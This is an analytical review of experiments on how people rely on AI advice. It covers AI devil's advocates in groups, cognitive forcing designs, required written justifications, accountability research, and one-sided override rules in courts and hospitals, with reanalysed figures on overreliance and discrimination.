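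Ten people in the study worked without AI, but the published figures give only their overall accuracy, 73%. Their scores varied much more than those of people with AI, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who saw the AI's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. This would make sense if seeing the AI's answers raised weak researchers' scores and lowered strong researchers' scores toward the AI's own 75%, though ten people are too few to establish this.

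### AI devil's advocates in group decisions

People in a group may keep quiet about a doubt to avoid contradicting their colleagues. An AI can raise objections without social or professional risk. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues tested an LLM devil's advocate in groups that were taking advice from another AI. According to Suh and colleagues, participants saw it as a useful collaborator in deciding how far to trust the advice. Their opinion doesn't show that it helped them reject wrong advice or accept correct advice.

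Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, report a large gain in accuracy. They asked 138 groups of three people to choose the best of three job candidates in a text chat. Everyone saw some facts about each candidate, but each person also had facts that the others lacked. The group could identify the best candidate only by sharing them. In two thirds of the groups, an AI summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when people seemed to be agreeing too quickly. The AI did not know which candidate was best.

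All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of groups with the AI and 32.6% of groups without it. Accuracy did not depend on whether the AI wrote to the whole group or privately to each member. Participants rated their workload about the same with and without the AI.

Córdova and colleagues tested the devil's advocate only in combination with the summaries and prompts, which could have raised accuracy on their own. When the AI wrote to the whole group, members shared an average of 2.3 of the private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without the AI.

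The measure of accuracy also depends on agreement. If two members choose the best candidate and the third does not, the group counts as wrong, but it becomes right if the third gives way. Groups with the AI had more than four times the odds of voting unanimously, and they sent nearly 60% more messages expressing agreement. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from people settling their differences rather than from more of them recognising the best candidate. The share of individual members who chose the best candidate would help to separate these explanations.

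An AI's objections may have less effect when some group members have power over others. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 48 people worked in groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors could decide whether the junior received a bonus. The groups discussed whom to promote or which contractor to hire, and the researchers gave the junior reasons to favour a bolder choice. In one of each group's two discussions, an AI posted a counterargument about every eight messages.

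With the AI, average satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.31 to 5.89 on a seven-point scale. People's sense that it was safe to disagree rose from 5.38 to 5.65 and their workload from 3.93 to 4.12, but neither change was statistically significant.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that added a way for juniors to disagree in secret. A junior could send an objection to the AI, which reworded it and posted it as its own. The AI also posted counterarguments it had generated itself, so that the seniors could not tell which objections came from the junior.

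| Juniors' average ratings (1–7) | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The secret channel seems to have made juniors feel worse because they watched the seniors dismiss their ideas. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors also found the channel demanding, since they had to decide what to tell the AI and then wait for its turn to speak.

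Only 12 juniors experienced each version of the AI. The results for counterarguments also don't appear to independently confirm the 2025 experiment, because the juniors' average safety rating and its standard deviation are the same in both papers (4.08 and 2.15). The larger experiment probably includes the original 12 groups.

Neither version of the AI clearly produced more dissent. Juniors sent about as many messages with either version as they did without the AI. They typed more when the AI relayed their objections, averaging 709 characters compared with 578, but this difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. About 80% of the groups' final decisions matched what the seniors preferred. The tasks had no correct answers, so we can't tell whether the groups should have listened to the juniors more.

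## Making people think before they see or accept the AI's answer

Users can skim arguments for and against an AI's answer as easily as they skim the answer itself. Cognitive forcing is meant to prevent this by adding a step that makes people think analytically before they decide. For example, the system may show the AI's answer only after users have given their own, or it may require them to answer a question about the AI's plan before using it.

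The idea comes from medicine, where many wrong diagnoses result from faulty reasoning rather than missing knowledge. Medical schools can teach doctors about biases in advance, while forcing steps make doctors check their reasoning during a diagnosis. Examples include a checklist, a "diagnostic time-out" to reconsider, or a requirement to rule out an alternative. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the method to AI advice, citing evidence that such steps improve diagnosis more than teaching about biases does.

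| What the user has to do | Why it might help | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first, then see the AI's answer | They form a view without an anchor, and a disagreement makes them curious about the AI's reasons | They may stick to their first answer |
| Wait for the AI's answer | They form a guess in the meantime and test the AI's answer against it | They may just wait |
| Request the AI's answer | They have a reason to read it, and are less likely to resist it than unsolicited advice | They may not ask when they need help |
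| Complete a partial explanation | They have to work out the rest | The missing part may contain the mistake |
| Answer questions about the advice | They examine parts they would have skipped | They may answer without thinking |

Thinking harder improves discrimination only if people can then tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose someone checks a share *t* of the AI's answers and accepts all the others. When they check, they reject a share *w* of the wrong answers and a share *r* of the right ones. Then:

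discrimination = *t* × (*w* − *r*)

Suppose forcing raises *t* from 20% to 60%. Someone who rejects 70% of the wrong answers they check and 10% of the right ones would accept 58% of all wrong answers instead of 86%, and 94% of right ones instead of 98%. Their discrimination would rise from 12 points to 36. Someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones, and rejects 40% of both when they check, would accept 76% of both instead of 92%. Their overreliance would fall, but their discrimination would stay at zero.

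### Replacing the carbohydrates in a meal

Buçinca and colleagues ran the experiment that started research on cognitive forcing with AI. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. Participants chose both ingredients from lists of about ten.

A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested four replacements, with the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each. It was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient. Anyone who compared its ingredient list with the picture could find the mistake.

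Some participants worked without AI. Others saw the suggestion and explanation right away, and some of them also saw a note of the AI's confidence when it was low. In the forcing designs, people had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion. The table gives results for choosing which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Plain explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
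| Right choices, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choices when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | – | 72% | 67% |
| Discrimination | – | 8 points | 19 points |

(The last two rows follow from the published accuracies and the AI's 75% accuracy.)

Cognitive forcing seems to have helped people tell right suggestions from wrong ones, as well as making them more sceptical. It reduced their acceptance of wrong suggestions by 16 points and of right ones by only about 5. The difference of about 11 points has a standard error of roughly 6. But forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing a wrong suggestion.

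Overall accuracy barely changed because the AI was usually right. Making people think first raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of questions the AI got wrong and lowered it by about 5 points on the rest, though that drop could be due to chance. If people responded the same way to a better AI, making them think first would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about four times in five.

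The evidence is weaker for the complete decision, which also included the replacement. People followed the AI's wrong suggestion in full 30% of the time with plain explanations and 26% with forcing, a difference that chance could explain. The published accuracies imply that they followed right suggestions 46% of the time with plain explanations and 41% with forcing. Discrimination, the gap between these rates, was therefore about 16 points with plain explanations and 15 with forcing. When the AI was wrong, people made the best complete choice more often with forcing (9% of the time) than with plain explanations (3%), but less often than without AI (18%).

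Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs. Only about 44 people used each one, so the experiment can't show whether they work equally well.

### Effort, liking and need for cognition

Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the more a design reduces overreliance, the less people like it. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than plain explanations (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but they found the task no more difficult. The differences in trust (3.72 against 3.91) and in wanting to use the system (3.62 against 3.78) were not statistically significant.

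The trade-off appears mainly in correlations across participants. Those who trusted and liked the AI more did worse when it was wrong. But people gave these ratings after using the AI, so those who had noticed its mistakes had good reason to trust it less. The correlations therefore don't show that people have to dislike a design for it to work.

The researchers also split participants at the median score for need for cognition. These figures are again for the choice of which ingredient to remove, and the acceptance rates for right advice are again calculated from the published accuracies.

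| | Wrong advice followed | Right advice followed | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| High need for cognition, plain explanations | 77% | 85% | 8 points |
| High need for cognition, forcing | 57% | 81% | 24 points |
| Low need for cognition, plain explanations | 50% | 57% | 7 points |
| Low need for cognition, forcing | 37% | 50% | 13 points |

With plain explanations, people with a high need for cognition (those who enjoy thinking) followed more of the AI's wrong advice than people with a low need for cognition did. This doesn't mean that they were more gullible, because those with a low need for cognition more often chose a different wrong answer.

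Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mostly benefits people with a high need for cognition and could widen the gap between them and people with a low need. Forcing reduced overreliance by 20 points in the high group, which was statistically significant, and by 13 points in the low group, which was not. But the reductions differ by only 7 points, with a standard error of about 11. When the AI was wrong, forcing also raised the share of right choices by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. The difference was larger for the complete decision, with gains of 9 points in the high group and 3 in the low group.

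Making people think first lowered trust and liking only among those with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking. This group seems to have benefited at least as much as the others. Their average trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56, while it stayed at 3.93 among people with a low need for cognition. A designer who relied on user ratings might therefore remove the step for people it was helping.

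### Face matching with a very accurate AI

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested forcing with an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. Participants decided whether two photographs of faces showed the same person. Delaying or withholding the AI's advice did not clearly change overall accuracy in any of the three experiments, compared with showing it at once.

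In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer automatically for half the pairs and had to request it for the other half, which they did for only 27% of those pairs. Having to ask lowered the odds that people's answers matched the AI's by about 13% when the AI was right and 29% when it was wrong. The 29% figure is uncertain because the AI was wrong on only six pairs per person in each half, and that reduction was not statistically significant. The results are consistent with people relying less on the AI in general, and becoming at most slightly better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

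The second experiment always showed the AI's answer but sometimes showed a score of how similar the faces were only if people asked for it. When they asked, they followed the AI less often than when the score appeared automatically. Kokje and colleagues conclude that providing the score on request reduced overreliance. But people probably asked when they already doubted the AI, as the researchers suggest, so they might have followed it less on those pairs even without the score. When the researchers compared all the pairs in each condition, providing the score only on request had no clear effect on accuracy, whether the AI was right or wrong.

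Making people request information can also have the opposite effect. Kokje and colleagues cite an object-classification study by Papenkordt in which people who requested explanations relied more on the AI. They rejected correct advice less often but accepted wrong advice just as often.

In the third experiment, 86 people answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. They switched from a wrong answer to right advice 59% of the time, and from a right answer to wrong advice 16% of the time. The difference, 43 points, is their discrimination among disagreements. It is high, but we can't compare it with the condition that showed advice immediately, because people in that condition didn't answer before seeing the advice.

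Final answers allow a fairer comparison:

| | AI's answer shown at once | AI's answer shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI when it was right | 94.0% | 95.7% |
| Final answer matched the AI when it was wrong | 28.3% | 37.6% |
| Discrimination | 66 points | 58 points |
| Final answers right | 92.3% | 93.2% |

(All but the last figure for advice after a disagreement follow from the published shares of each kind of decision.)

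Kokje and colleagues conclude that people follow the AI's advice less when they see it only after disagreeing with the AI, which reduces overreliance but increases underreliance. But they compared cases where people had already disagreed with the AI to a set that included many cases where people would have agreed anyway. Across all cases, people who answered first ended up matching the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

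Part of the problem is that people had no chance to reconsider when they made the same mistake as the AI, which happened in about 26% of the cases where the AI was wrong. In the other cases, seeing the AI's wrong answer persuaded some people to switch to it. Accuracy was still slightly higher than when the AI's answer appeared immediately, because people followed the AI more often and it was usually right.

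### Leaving out part of the explanation

A partial explanation gives users something to check but makes them work out the rest themselves. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested partial explanations in two studies, reported in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone received an AI's suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one.

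People accepted the most wrong suggestions with no explanation, fewer with a partial one, and the fewest with a full one. This casts doubt on the idea that withholding information helps by making people think. The partial explanation may have helped because of the information it included.

Both tasks allow users to check an answer themselves. If the AI suggests a path with links of 4, 3 and 5, someone can add them to get 12 and look for a shorter path. A full explanation may have made such checks easier, as the highlighted path did in large mazes. Or people may just have become more sceptical of all the suggestions.

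As in the meal experiment, people with a high need for cognition benefited more, this time from the AI's explanations. Ability and confidence also matter. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (De Jong, 2026) reports that participants engaged with cognitive forcing when they felt able to reason independently and otherwise relied on the AI. This makes sense if people weigh the effort of checking against its likely benefit. It also means that forcing may help least on the problems people find hardest, where they are least able to notice a mistake unaided.

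De Jong suggests that holding back the AI's answer may help novices learn to reason for themselves but may feel tedious to experts who can already judge the advice. A system could adapt to each user, but it would first have to assess their competence, and professionals may not want software to decide how much help they need.

### Questions about an AI's plan

Chatbots increasingly present a plan before they write a document, and users have to judge whether the plan is sensible. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan help users do this. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans were deliberately flawed, with an incorrect step, a missing step or irrelevant steps.

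Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind at least one step of the AI's plan. When the AI planned to begin a library notice with an engaging sentence, for example, one possible assumption was that members are more likely to read a notice that starts with a clear, appealing summary. Other participants had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

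Ghosh and colleagues then checked participants' written feedback to see whether they had noticed the flaws. People who answered only the assumption questions were the least likely to miss a flaw and also the least likely to reject a sound plan. We would expect this pattern if the questions helped people tell flawed plans from sound ones, since questions that only made people more sceptical would have led them to reject more sound plans.

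However, most of these differences could be due to chance. The assumption questions led to significantly higher accuracy and less overreliance than the what-if questions, but they did not do significantly better than no questions on either measure. There were no significant differences in how often people rejected sound plans. The main results therefore suggest that one forcing step worked better than another, but they don't show that either worked better than having no forcing step.

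The paper's appendix makes the result harder to interpret. In its adjusted analysis, accuracy is lower with assumption questions (33%) than with no questions (52%), and higher on flawed plans than on sound ones. Both patterns are the opposite of the main results. The researchers may have accidentally reversed the coding of right and wrong answers. If so, accuracy would be 67% with assumption questions and 48% with no questions, but the appendix also gives conflicting tests of whether that difference is significant.

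The assumption questions may have worked better than the what-if questions because they gave people specific ideas about what to check, rather than because of the kind of thinking they required. GPT-4o wrote the assumption questions for each step of each plan, with possible answers to choose from, while the what-if questions followed the same template every time.

People rated the two kinds of question together as more helpful than either kind alone, although the combination did not clearly improve their judgements. Unlike Buçinca and colleagues, Ghosh and colleagues found little sign that forcing worked differently for people with different thinking styles. Their model of accuracy did not improve significantly when they let the effect of forcing vary with traits including need for cognition.

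### Supporting a decision without recommending one

Designs that force people to think first usually still end with a recommendation. In *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, Zhang and Reicherts (2025) contrast two kinds of AI support. One offers a complete solution for people to accept, reject or edit, and the other gives more incremental help. An AI for pilots, for example, could point out constraints at nearby airports without saying where to land. The pilots would reason toward a decision instead of starting with the AI's choice and looking for reasons to accept or reject it.

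*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches in a simulated investment task. Twenty-one people built a diversified portfolio for a cautious investor from 31 funds. Most had experience with such investments. Each participant used both kinds of AI, in random order. One recommended funds to buy or sell. The other prompted participants to write down their plan and reasons, then inserted comments about risks or gaps. The researchers instructed this second AI not to recommend specific funds, although it sometimes did in early tests.

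| | AI that recommended funds | AI that commented on the user's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the decision | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Funds examined | 12.9 | 19.7 |
| Trades that reflected the AI's influence | 45% | 23% |
| Felt confident in the decision | 86% | 67% |
| Satisfied after seeing the results | 43% | 67% |
| Said the AI gave new insights | 67% | 52% |

Participants examined more funds when they had to write their own plan. They spent most of the extra time writing, before they saw any comments. Once they had the AI's input, they took about the same time to start trading with either system (1.8 minutes after comments and 2.1 after recommendations).

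The researchers measured influence differently for the two AIs. For the AI that recommended funds, they counted every trade that matched a recommendation, including any the person would have made anyway. For the AI that commented, they counted trades that differed from the written plan, even if the person had changed their mind for another reason. The 45% and 23% figures are therefore poor evidence that people deferred less to comments than to recommendations.

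Reicherts and colleagues report slightly better outcomes with comments than with recommendations, but the differences were inconsistent. Participants added an average of 3.0 countries to their portfolios after comments and 2.3 after recommendations, though both numbers varied widely between people. The balance across industries improved slightly more with recommendations. The researchers ran no significance tests, and satisfaction with the results depended partly on future prices the researchers had invented.

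The study can't show whether comments helped people tell right advice from wrong, because it didn't include right and wrong advice. Researchers also need a different measure when the AI gives no recommendation. Nobody can accept a wrong answer that the AI never proposes, so overreliance in that sense falls to zero even if decisions get worse. A false comment about a fund's risk could still mislead an investor. Reicherts and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which pilots relied less on faulty AI when it gave continuous support instead of recommendations. To test whether such support improves judgement, researchers could put errors into some of the information and compare the quality of people's final decisions when they have this support, when they work alone and when they get a recommendation.

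## Requiring a written justification

A system can also make users write down why they are accepting or rejecting an AI's advice. Unlike prepared questions about a plan, this step doesn't require designers to know what might be wrong with the advice. It could reduce overreliance by making careless acceptance more work, by exposing gaps in the user's own reasoning, or by making the user expect to have to justify the decision to someone.

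Suppose an AI proposes eight changes to a report, and the user can accept them all with one click. If the software requires a sentence justifying each change, the user saves less time by not reading the changes, but only if it is hard to write a passable sentence without reading them. A user who tries to explain a change may also discover that they don't know why it is an improvement. And if their manager will see the sentences, they have a reputation to protect.

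Designers would build the step differently depending on which of these effects matters. Someone else has to read the explanation only if the benefit comes from having an audience rather than from explaining. In that case, what the reader thinks of the AI may affect what people write.

### Eight suggestions, four of them flawed

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested the requirement in a university data science course. Students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for using educational data to settle a debate about teaching. GPT-4.1 then suggested eight revisions to each proposal, four sound and four deliberately flawed.

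One flawed suggestion offered an invented or misapplied theory with fake references. The others recommended an irrelevant data source, drew an illogical conclusion from possible results, or moved the hypothesis after a long background section, which doesn't suit a proposal. A note warned all students that AI content can include mistakes.

The main comparison involved 129 students. All of them accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, and 64 also had to write a brief reason for every decision.

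| | No reason required | Reason required |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Discrimination | 16 points | 45 points |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

Having to give reasons helped students tell sound suggestions from flawed ones, rather than just making them more sceptical of all suggestions. On average, they accepted 1.6 of the four flawed suggestions instead of 2.6, and acceptance fell for all four kinds of flaw. Acceptance of sound suggestions rose slightly, though this could be due to chance.

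In the meal experiment on cognitive forcing, people rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, a tradeoff that gets worse as the AI improves. Tao and colleagues found no such tradeoff. If 10% of suggestions were flawed and students accepted sound and flawed ones at the same rates as in the study, 83% of their decisions would be right with the written justification requirement and 76% without it. If the rise in acceptance of sound suggestions was due to chance, the gain would shrink from 7 points to about 2. Students who accepted every suggestion would be right 90% of the time, although a student may reasonably reject a sound suggestion as a matter of taste.

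The requirement also raised the median time spent on the decisions from about two minutes to five among students who did not accept everything.

A further 62 students could accept all the suggestions, reject them all, or choose some, as in many commercial writing tools. Of these, 32% accepted everything, almost the same share as among students who had to decide on each suggestion without giving reasons. Extra clicks alone therefore seem to have changed little. (A software fault stopped this group from selecting several suggestions, so the researchers could not compare their individual choices.)

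Tao and colleagues attribute the effect to asking students for a reason. But they acknowledge that it could also have come from the extra time this took, or from the hint that some suggestions deserved doubt. They think the hint is an unlikely explanation because students didn't reject more of the sound suggestions. That rules out the possibility that the hint made students suspicious of every suggestion, but it could still have made them read more carefully and so reject mostly flawed ones. Tao and colleagues suggest adding a comparison group that writes an equally long response without evaluating anything.

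The experiment covered one session of one course, and half the suggestions were flawed, far more than a student would normally see. The researchers did not measure whether the revised proposals were better.

### What the students wrote

Students often gave weak reasons for their decisions. For every flawed suggestion, the most common justification for accepting it was a vague endorsement such as "worth adding". Some students applied a general rule, such as that extra evidence always helps, without asking whether this evidence did. Others repeated the benefits stated in the AI's advice, especially for the change in structure. Some rejected every flawed suggestion with the same words, "Not really necessary". The acceptance rates count these rejections as good judgement whether or not the students had thought about the suggestions.

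Students were good at explaining what was wrong with the illogical conclusion, which they could spot by following the reasoning, but they did worse with the invented theory. Of those who rejected the theory, only 14 questioned whether it was true, and another 18 rejected it solely because it contradicted their hypothesis or seemed irrelevant to it.

Those 18 students made the right decision, but their reason would not have led them to reject an AI-invented theory that supported their hypothesis. Written reasons may therefore do less to reduce confirmation bias. Some students also rejected the suggestion because it raised a counterargument, although good academic writing addresses counterarguments.

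Students who recognised the fabrication often relied on what they already knew about theories of learning. Tao and colleagues worry that requiring a justification could mostly help people who are already well prepared, but they could not test this because the activity was anonymous and they had no measure of students' prior knowledge.

Teachers have started requiring written justifications anyway. Tao and colleagues cite a report of instructors in Australia who assess students on a "decision log", in which students write 50 to 75 words justifying each decision to use or reject an AI's output. A log covering eight suggestions would be 400 to 600 words, longer than the average proposal in Tao and colleagues' experiment (359 words), and students may be tempted to fill it with padding.

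They also describe a writing course by Alshehri and colleagues that included such logs. Students wrote more fluently afterwards and rated their own critical thinking about digital material more highly. But the course also taught a method for working with AI, so the logs may have contributed little.

### Answering to an audience

The students in Tao and colleagues' study worked anonymously and for no grade, so the expectation of being judged probably explains little of their improvement. A log that a teacher marks or a manager reads adds that expectation, which psychologists call accountability. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability weakens biases, has no effect on them or makes them worse.

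Wilkins (2019), summarising the review in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, reports that the benefits were usually largest when people knew before deciding that they would have to answer to someone whose views they did not know. Philip Tetlock told Beck (2017) in an interview that people also need to respect the audience and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. In his view, most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

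An experiment with 325 people shows why the timing matters. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked participants for their opinions on four political issues, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some participants expected their answers to remain confidential, while others expected to justify them in a recorded conversation with a liberal, a conservative or someone whose views they did not know. Participants listed their thoughts on each issue either before or after stating an opinion.

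The researchers scored the complexity of the thoughts from 1 to 7. A score of 1 means the person considered only one side of the issue, and a score of 3 means they recognised at least two.

| Whom people expected to answer to | Thoughts listed before giving an opinion | Thoughts listed after giving an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
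| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Accountability led people to consider more sides of the issue when they had not yet committed themselves and could not guess what their listener wanted to hear. Once people had stated an opinion, accountability made their thinking simpler. They looked for reasons why they were right, which Tetlock and colleagues call defensive bolstering.

People who knew the listener's views tended to move toward them. On a seven-point scale where higher scores are more liberal, opinions averaged 5.49 for a liberal listener and 4.37 for a conservative one, compared with 4.80 when nobody would ask about them. Opinions shifted only when people listed their thoughts before giving an opinion, which suggests they had persuaded themselves rather than just said what the listener wanted to hear.

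More complex thinking isn't necessarily more accurate, and these questions had no correct answers. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers cite experiments in which accountability improved people's probability estimates and made them take contrary evidence more seriously. In others, it made people cling to failing projects and pay more attention to uninformative details.

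Accountability can also change which mistakes people make without improving their judgement. Tetlock and Mellers imagine analysts who are equally good at recognising a secret nuclear weapons programme. An analyst who dreads missing a real programme will raise more false alarms than one who dreads raising a false alarm. Similarly, a user who expects blame for following bad AI advice might reject more of the AI's advice, both good and bad.

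The audience's preferences also matter at work. *Do the Right Thing* reports a simulated meeting with advertising staff, in which accountability could lead them to stress information acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. An employee whose manager has just bought an expensive AI system may find agreeing with the system the easiest decision to defend.

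### Accountability and automation bias

Linda Skitka, one of the psychologists behind the 1989 experiment, later studied people working with automated systems. *Automation*, her report for NASA, describes a flight simulation in which 80 students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and map were always right.

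Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while those working without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave wrong instructions that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Overall, though, the aid raised the number of correct responses from about 84 out of 100 to 89.

This is stronger evidence of automation bias than most experiments on AI advice provide. The contradicting information was on the screen, students knew it was more reliable than the aid, and the group without the aid shows that people could easily catch the missed events.

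In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability with a similar flight task. People who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. Accountability for accuracy gives people a reason to check the gauges, and the task made checking possible.

There is less evidence from other settings. Wilkins found only one other published study of accountability with automation, apparently the experiment in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*. In it, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat, with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more mistakes, but not among students who were held accountable. Those students may have recognised the aid's errors or stopped following its advice.

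Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that extra accountability did not significantly change professional pilots' performance in a simulator. Pilots who reported feeling accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. Pilots are also responsible for their passengers' safety every day, so an experimenter's instructions may have added little.

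In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins studied 40 people who managed resources with an AI agent. The half who expected to justify their strategy shared more with the agent. Wilkins's thesis, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that the researchers told the other half that no data were being collected. Some of the difference may come from that half making less effort because they thought their results didn't count. The experiment also measured cooperation, not whether people could recognise wrong advice.

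### Reasons written after the decision, or by an AI

The 1989 results support a common objection to written justifications, that people decide first and then invent reasons. People answer "Why did you accept this?" after they have committed to a decision, which is when accountability made people's thinking simpler. Asking for the reason before the accept button becomes available might avoid this. Asking "What would make this suggestion wrong?" might also avoid it, since an honest answer requires people to look for objections.

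Rationalisation can't fully explain Tao and colleagues' results. If students had only invented reasons for decisions they would have made anyway, they would have accepted just as many flawed suggestions. But the vague reasons they gave for the 41% they accepted look much like rationalisation, and writing them down may have made students more attached to their mistakes. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to give reasons before or after deciding, then show them evidence against the AI's advice and count how many change their minds.

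People can also have an AI write the justification. This takes seconds, so accepting advice carelessly takes little effort again, and users no longer have to explain anything to themselves. The audience still reads an argument, but the user may not have read or understood it, so a polished justification is little evidence that anyone checked the advice.

Students who complete decision logs at home could realistically have AI write their justifications. In Tao and colleagues' class, 46% of students reported using AI on their first drafts, mostly to improve the writing. Researchers could measure the harm by giving half the participants a button that drafts each justification. If the requirement works by making people reason, those with the button should accept about as many flawed suggestions as people who give no reasons.

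A conversation about a decision would be harder to evade than a written justification, and it is what participants in the 1989 experiment expected. A teacher could pick two entries from each student's log and ask about them, which would give students a reason to understand every entry, even those they didn't write themselves.

Another option is to check whether the decisions were right. A written reason makes people accountable for their process, and Tetlock and Mellers report a concern that process accountability can turn into bureaucratic ritual. Accountability for outcomes avoids this but can punish people for bad luck. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), forecasters who were accountable for both their process and their accuracy were more accurate than those accountable only for their process. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, payment for right answers together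 with feedback greatly improved discrimination without written reasons. But many decisions are never clearly shown to be right or wrong, and others are only years later.

### Which choice needs a reason

Tao and colleagues' students had to justify acceptances and rejections alike. Many rules instead demand a reason only from people who depart from a recommendation. Suppose a wrong decision costs someone 100, in whatever units they care about, and writing a reason costs them 20. They should reject the AI's answer when:

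chance the AI is wrong × 100 > chance the AI is right × 100 + 20

| Choice that needs a reason | Reject the AI's answer if the chance that it is wrong is above |
|---|---|
| Both, or neither | 50% |
| Rejecting only | 60% |
| Accepting only | 40% |

A one-sided rule therefore changes how willing people are to follow the AI without helping them judge when it is wrong. Requiring a justification only for overrides could be useful if people override a good system too often. But it requires extra thought from people who have usually examined the AI's answer already, and none from those who accept the answer without reading it.

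In the experiment on greenhouse gas figures, people similarly had extra work only when they rejected a figure, because they then had to type in a correction. This requirement made them reject fewer figures, both right and wrong.

Courts have tried rules of this kind with risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit another crime. The Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to pretrial release* requires courts to release defendants without upfront payment if their drug charges would normally lead to probation, unless the court has considered the risk report and finds clear and convincing evidence that the defendant might flee or endanger others. A court that refuses release must give its reasons in a written order.

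This rule favours release, whatever the risk score. If the score is low, a judge who detains the defendant goes against both the score and the legal default. If the score is high, a judge who follows it and detains the defendant has to write an order, but one who releases the defendant despite the score does not.

Kentucky's judges did not become deferential to risk assessments when the assessments became mandatory. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that if judges had always followed the associated recommendations, release of low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points. The actual rise was smaller. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* found that whether people stayed in jail depended on where in the state they lived.

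These figures can't isolate the effect of written reasons, because they include many defendants the drug law did not cover. They also don't show that judges were wrong to depart from the scores. A judge may have information that the tool doesn't use, and nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released.

The judges probably resisted because writing a reason is a small burden compared with the blame for a bad release. Suppose a judge rates how bad each outcome would be for them: 100 for wrongly detaining someone and 1,000 for releasing someone who then commits a serious crime. Without having to write a reason, the judge would detain anyone with more than a 9% chance of committing such a crime. If every detention also required a written reason, which the judge rates at 20, the threshold would rise only to 11%.

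Hospitals use one-sided rules too. Doctors often have to give a reason in their prescribing software when they dismiss a warning, but not when they follow it. If most warnings are false alarms, doctors have a strong incentive to learn the shortest reason the software accepts.

The records from such a system can also mislead anyone who audits them. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Doctors reject 20 of the wrong ones and accept the other 30, and they also reject 20 correct ones. The log contains 40 reasons, and the doctor was mistaken in half of those cases. An auditor who reads only the log would conclude that doctors override the software too often, because the 30 wrong recommendations they accepted left no entry.

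## Whether experimental gains carry over to everyday use

Experiments on these aids often make the AI wrong in 25% to 50% of cases, so that researchers see enough mistakes to measure how people handle them. An AI in everyday use may be wrong much less often. An aid that makes people more sceptical would then have fewer chances to stop them following wrong advice, and more chances to make them reject correct advice.

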